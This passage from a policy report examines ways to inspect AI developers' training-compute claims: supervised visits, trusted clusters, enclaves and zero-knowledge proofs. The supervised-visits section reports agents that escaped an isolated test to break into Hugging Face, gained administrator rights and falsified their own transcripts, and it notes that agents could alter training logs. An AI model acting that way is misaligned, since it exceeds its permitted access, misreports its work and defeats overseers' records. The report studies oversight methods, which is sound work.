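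The regulator did not need real earnings in a test file, because dummy figures would have tested the system equally well and given the thieves nothing. The stolen figures were valuable only until the companies published them, usually soon after, whereas a training recipe could stay valuable for years.

In March 2026, attackers breached the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, traces the breach to a compromised version of Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. The Commission had installed it through normal updates. On 19 March the attackers used it to obtain a key to one of the Commission's Amazon Web Services accounts. The Commission's security staff received their first alerts five days later.

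The attackers took 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data (340 gigabytes uncompressed), and a criminal group published it on 28 March. The data included names, email addresses and some messages. The account supported websites for up to 71 clients, including at least 29 other EU bodies. A spokesman said the attack had not affected the Commission's internal systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *European Commission’s Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026). SecurityWeek reported that it was the second breach the Commission had confirmed that year.

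Nothing in these accounts suggests that the thieves reached documents about AI models. A theft of the same size from a store of training records would still have been serious. In the worked example, 340 gigabytes would hold the token data for two and a half segments, or the settings and logs of a great many runs, but only a third of a weights-only checkpoint.

The breach also supports the concern about storing several developers' records in one place, because a single stolen key exposed data from dozens of organisations.

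Article 78's limit on what authorities may request therefore matters more than its security provisions. A regulator can safely hold the summaries and the 64 kilobytes of hashes. The developer can keep the checkpoints, data and settings for the few months before the inspection, in storage where any alteration would be detected. A paid custodian makes most sense for records that must stay available even if the developer stops cooperating, such as the cluster accounts. The inspector then has to examine the records where they are held.

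### Supervised visits

The simplest way to inspect records without copying them is to visit the place where they are kept. The best-documented recent example of a visit concerns the behaviour of AI agents rather than training compute, but it shows what visitors can achieve in a developer's offices.

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation from each other, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three researchers spent six days on the premises over three visits and had seven agreed questions. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July,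 and could redact any non-public information from their report.

Goyal and colleagues call this the only outside investigation of the incident, although OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the security company CrowdStrike also helped validate its findings. No law required the visit. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident did not fall under California's reporting requirement, which covers a narrow class of events involving death, injury or catastrophic risk.

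The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems, but they could request data. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them another 1,196, some of which overlapped with the first set. OpenAI found these with a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. The researchers substantially expanded and revised their report because of the larger set. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, but could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

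To test whether the transcripts were complete, the researchers picked 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. A compute inspector could run a similar check by picking random jobs from the cluster's accounting records and asking for the transcript of each.

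Some transcripts were inaccurate. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Some made the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. The researchers found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. All the cases they found were small tests, but they might have missed better-hidden ones. By 19 July agents also had administrator rights over the system that stored the message board, which OpenAI did not copy until 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the copy but can't rule it out.

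An AI agent with access to training logs might change them without anyone at the company knowing. People who worry about tampering usually think of a dishonest developer and overlook this risk. Hashes protect against such changes only if the software sends each record's hash outside the developer's systems as soon as it writes the record.

The researchers also depended on OpenAI for their tools. A typical transcript ran to millions of tokens, so they used about $400,000 of free credits to have OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the data. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The researchers found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

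They also knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They said this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about losing future invitations.

Inspectors on a visit of this kind see a great deal of raw material. The private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and the company allowed 30 of them into the public version. A ban on notes or copies, like the one Illinois permits, can't make inspectors forget what they saw, so confidentiality depends on their discretion.

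A visit to check a compute claim would expose careless errors in totals and inconsistent accounts. It would miss a run that the developer had left out of every file it showed the inspectors. A well-forged transcript would also pass unless the inspectors re-ran some of it. In the worked example, a thousand chips at peak speed would take about six days to re-run five segments. If the inspectors used the developer's chips, however, they would have to trust that the reported results were accurate.

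### The trusted cluster

Shavit's trusted cluster is meant to solve that problem. It is a set of chips that both sides have examined, with no permanent storage and no connection to outside networks. A neutral party could run it, or the two sides could guard it together. An inspection would go as follows.

1. During training, the developer saves the files of its training transcript.
2. It sends the inspector hashes of all these files and of the fragments of weights that its chips have logged. It may also report how far the weights moved between checkpoints.
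3. The inspector picks some chips to examine in person. The examination confirms each chip's serial number, reads its logged hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
4. The inspector picks the segments to check and gives their hashes to the cluster. The developer loads the files themselves.
5. The cluster hashes the developer's files and compares the results with the inspector's list, so the developer can't substitute others.
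6. It re-runs the segment from the earlier checkpoint. It then checks that the matching part of the new weights is within the permitted distance of the fragment logged by the chip.
7. It reports a pass or a fail. A fail leads to an investigation.

After a pass, the inspector can run further programs on the same files. These programs might add up the compute, calculate the share of steps that used reinforcement learning, examine a random sample of the data, or test the finished model.

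In the worked example, the developer would bring in about 14 terabytes for each segment, which fits on a few drives. The cluster would need 88 H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the model and its optimizer state. At peak speed, those 88 chips would take 13 days to re-run one segment. At 40% of peak speed and two dollars per chip-hour, as assumed earlier, each segment would cost about $140,000 in chip time.

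Shavit expects that each type of chip may need its own cluster, because a re-run on different hardware can differ too much from the original. Like Choi and colleagues, he suggests letting the developer recompute parts of the run in its own data centre, in which case the neutral cluster might not need to train anything large. Inspectors would also have to visit the chips. Shavit estimated in 2023 that about 232 inspectors could detect runs of around 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips worldwide. The nuclear agency employed 280 inspectors at the time.

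A pass-or-fail result reveals almost no information. The results for 300 segments would total 300 bits, about as much as a sentence of 40 letters. The further programs are riskier, because a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret number. For example, 17 well-chosen questions would identify the width of any layer up to 131,072 wide. The developer therefore has good reason to read each program before it runs and to limit the total output.

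That precaution conflicts with the advantage inspectors gain from keeping their tests secret. Shavit wants them to build up a set of secret tests, much as nuclear inspectors don't disclose all their methods. A developer that reviews the tests after handing over its hashes can't adapt the current run to them, but it can prepare for them in the next one. A neutral reviewer could keep the tests secret for longer by checking the programs for leaks without showing them to the developer.

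The developer may also worry that the machines used for the test contain a hidden transmitter, while the inspector may worry that they are rigged to report a pass. Because the developer's training code runs during the test, the program that compares the weights should run on separate hardware that this code can't access. Shavit cites a partial precedent, the secure rooms where the US Census Bureau lets researchers work with confidential data. The precedent is only partial because those researchers want accurate results as much as the bureau does, whereas a developer under inspection may not.

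Even a perfectly built cluster would have the weaknesses of any re-run. It would accept a forged transcript that stayed within the permitted distance, and it would not detect another model that the developer had trained on undeclared chips.

### Re-running small blocks in an enclave

A secure enclave could allow some inspections without a special building. It is a protected part of a processor that runs known code on data the processor's operator can't read. The processor signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code it is running. An inspector can check the attestation remotely before trusting the result.

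*Trusting What You Cannot See* describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights they aren't allowed to see. AFTUNE checks training in blocks because a large model doesn't fit in one enclave. The company records states at the edges of each block, including the signals that pass in both directions between neighbouring groups of layers, and sends the customer hashes of everything it records.

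Later, the customer chooses a block, say four layers over three steps. An enclave on the company's premises loads the recorded inputs, checks their hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results, allowing for rounding. Only the outcome leaves the enclave. Neighbouring blocks share recorded edges, so the company can't fit a false block between two genuine ones without creating a mismatch.

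Training runs at full speed on ordinary chips because the enclave is used only for checking. AFTUNE reports tests on real enclaves with several families of open models, using both full fine-tuning and methods that adjust only some of the weights. In these tests, overhead was low during training and modest for checking.

Those results don't carry over to pretraining, where the batches are much larger. Suppose the model in the worked example has 100 layers, each about 20,000 numbers wide. Recording the signals that cross a single boundary between layers would take about 2.7 terabytes per step, or 2.7 exabytes over a million steps. That is almost 400 times the size of all the checkpoints combined. So the developer would have to wait until the inspector had chosen a step, then re-run it to recreate the signals.

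Checking one layer for one step takes about 10¹⁸ operations. An ordinary server processor performing 10¹³ operations a second would need 28 hours for that check and more than 300 years for a full segment. Many enclaves could check different blocks at the same time, so a few hundred blocks would be manageable. Some AI chips now have their own enclaves, which could make larger blocks practical, but support is still uneven.

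The inspector would learn only whether the chosen blocks were consistent, which is about as little as the trusted cluster reveals. The weak point is the enclave. AFTUNE excludes attacks on the enclave from its analysis, and Shavit considers it generally understood that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation. In October 2025 researchers published one such attack, TEE.fail, which used a memory probe costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD enclaves.

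A cloud company might not risk its reputation to cheat one customer in this way, but a developer facing a ban on its main product has more to gain and has the machine in its own building. If the developer could forge the attestation, any false claim it made would pass inspection. The attestation would therefore be much better evidence if the inspector also guarded the room holding the machine, but that would remove most of the enclave's convenience.

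AFTUNE also assumes that the customer supplies the training data and that fine-tuning starts from a model whose hash the company has already published. A regulator could not assume either, because it receives both the data and the starting model from the developer. It would therefore also need the early commitment to the data and Shavit's check on the starting weights.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

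A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer convince an inspector of a fact about its files without showing anyone the files or relying on special hardware. The developer's computer turns a calculation into a set of equations and produces a short proof that the developer has secret values, such as a model's weights, that satisfy the equations. The inspector can check the proof quickly and learns nothing about the secret values beyond the fact proved.

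Working with the equations takes a great deal of computing. *Trusting What You Cannot See* puts the overhead of leading systems at thousands of times the computing needed for the plain calculation, and those systems only run a model, not train it. At a factor of 1,000, proving one training step in the worked example would take about as much computing as re-running a whole segment.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that proved training steps for VGG-11, a small image model, at about 15 minutes per step. At that rate, proving a million steps would take about 28 years, even if the model in the worked example were as small as VGG-11.

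Their own system avoids this burden by instead proving how a model scores on test texts. The inspector first chooses a measure, such as the model's loss. The developer then commits to the weights before the inspector reveals the texts, so the developer can't tune the model to them. Finally, the developer proves the committed model's score.

Producing the proofs for a 512-token text took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. The times cover the model's main operations measured one by one, not a complete proof. If the time to produce proofs grew in proportion to model size beyond 13 billion parameters, one such text would take about 84 minutes for the model in the worked example.

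These proofs show what a model can do but not how the developer made it. They leave out the backward pass, which computes how to correct each weight, and the optimizer, which applies the corrections. A proof therefore takes no longer for a model trained over a million steps than for one trained over ten, and it can't establish how much compute the training used.

Estimating compute from the proved loss would not catch a developer that reported half its true compute. By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, training the model in the worked example on half as much data would halve the compute and raise the loss from about 1.800 to 1.814. Better data or a better design could easily account for a difference that small.

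The method would be more useful for other claims. An inspector could confirm that a model refuses dangerous requests at a stated rate, or that it improved on an earlier committed checkpoint. Liang and colleagues also suggest measuring the loss on a particular text to look for signs that the model memorised it. As with other membership tests, a high loss would not prove that the text was missing from the training data. The proof also doesn't show that customers are using the committed model.

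Inspection still reveals some information. The inspector has to know the model's architecture, which is part of the recipe, and learns the exact score for every test. Loss figures are commercially sensitive, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's charts showed. An inspector allowed unlimited tests could also use the same memorisation check to look for people's private details.

In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) prove a link between a model and its data. An authority signs an approved dataset, such as a hospital's records, and the developer proves that an answer came from a model tied to that dataset, without revealing the dataset or the model. They report producing proofs in less than a second by not proving each training step, so the method can't count training operations. The proof also seems unable to expose a developer that trained on a second, undisclosed dataset.

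Zero-knowledge proofs could already help with one small part of a compute inspection. An inspector looking for segments where the weights moved unusually far must rely on the developer's list of distances, which might be false. Shavit notes that standard tools could prove the distance between two hashed checkpoints without revealing the weights. The inspector could then choose the most suspicious segments for the trusted cluster to re-run.
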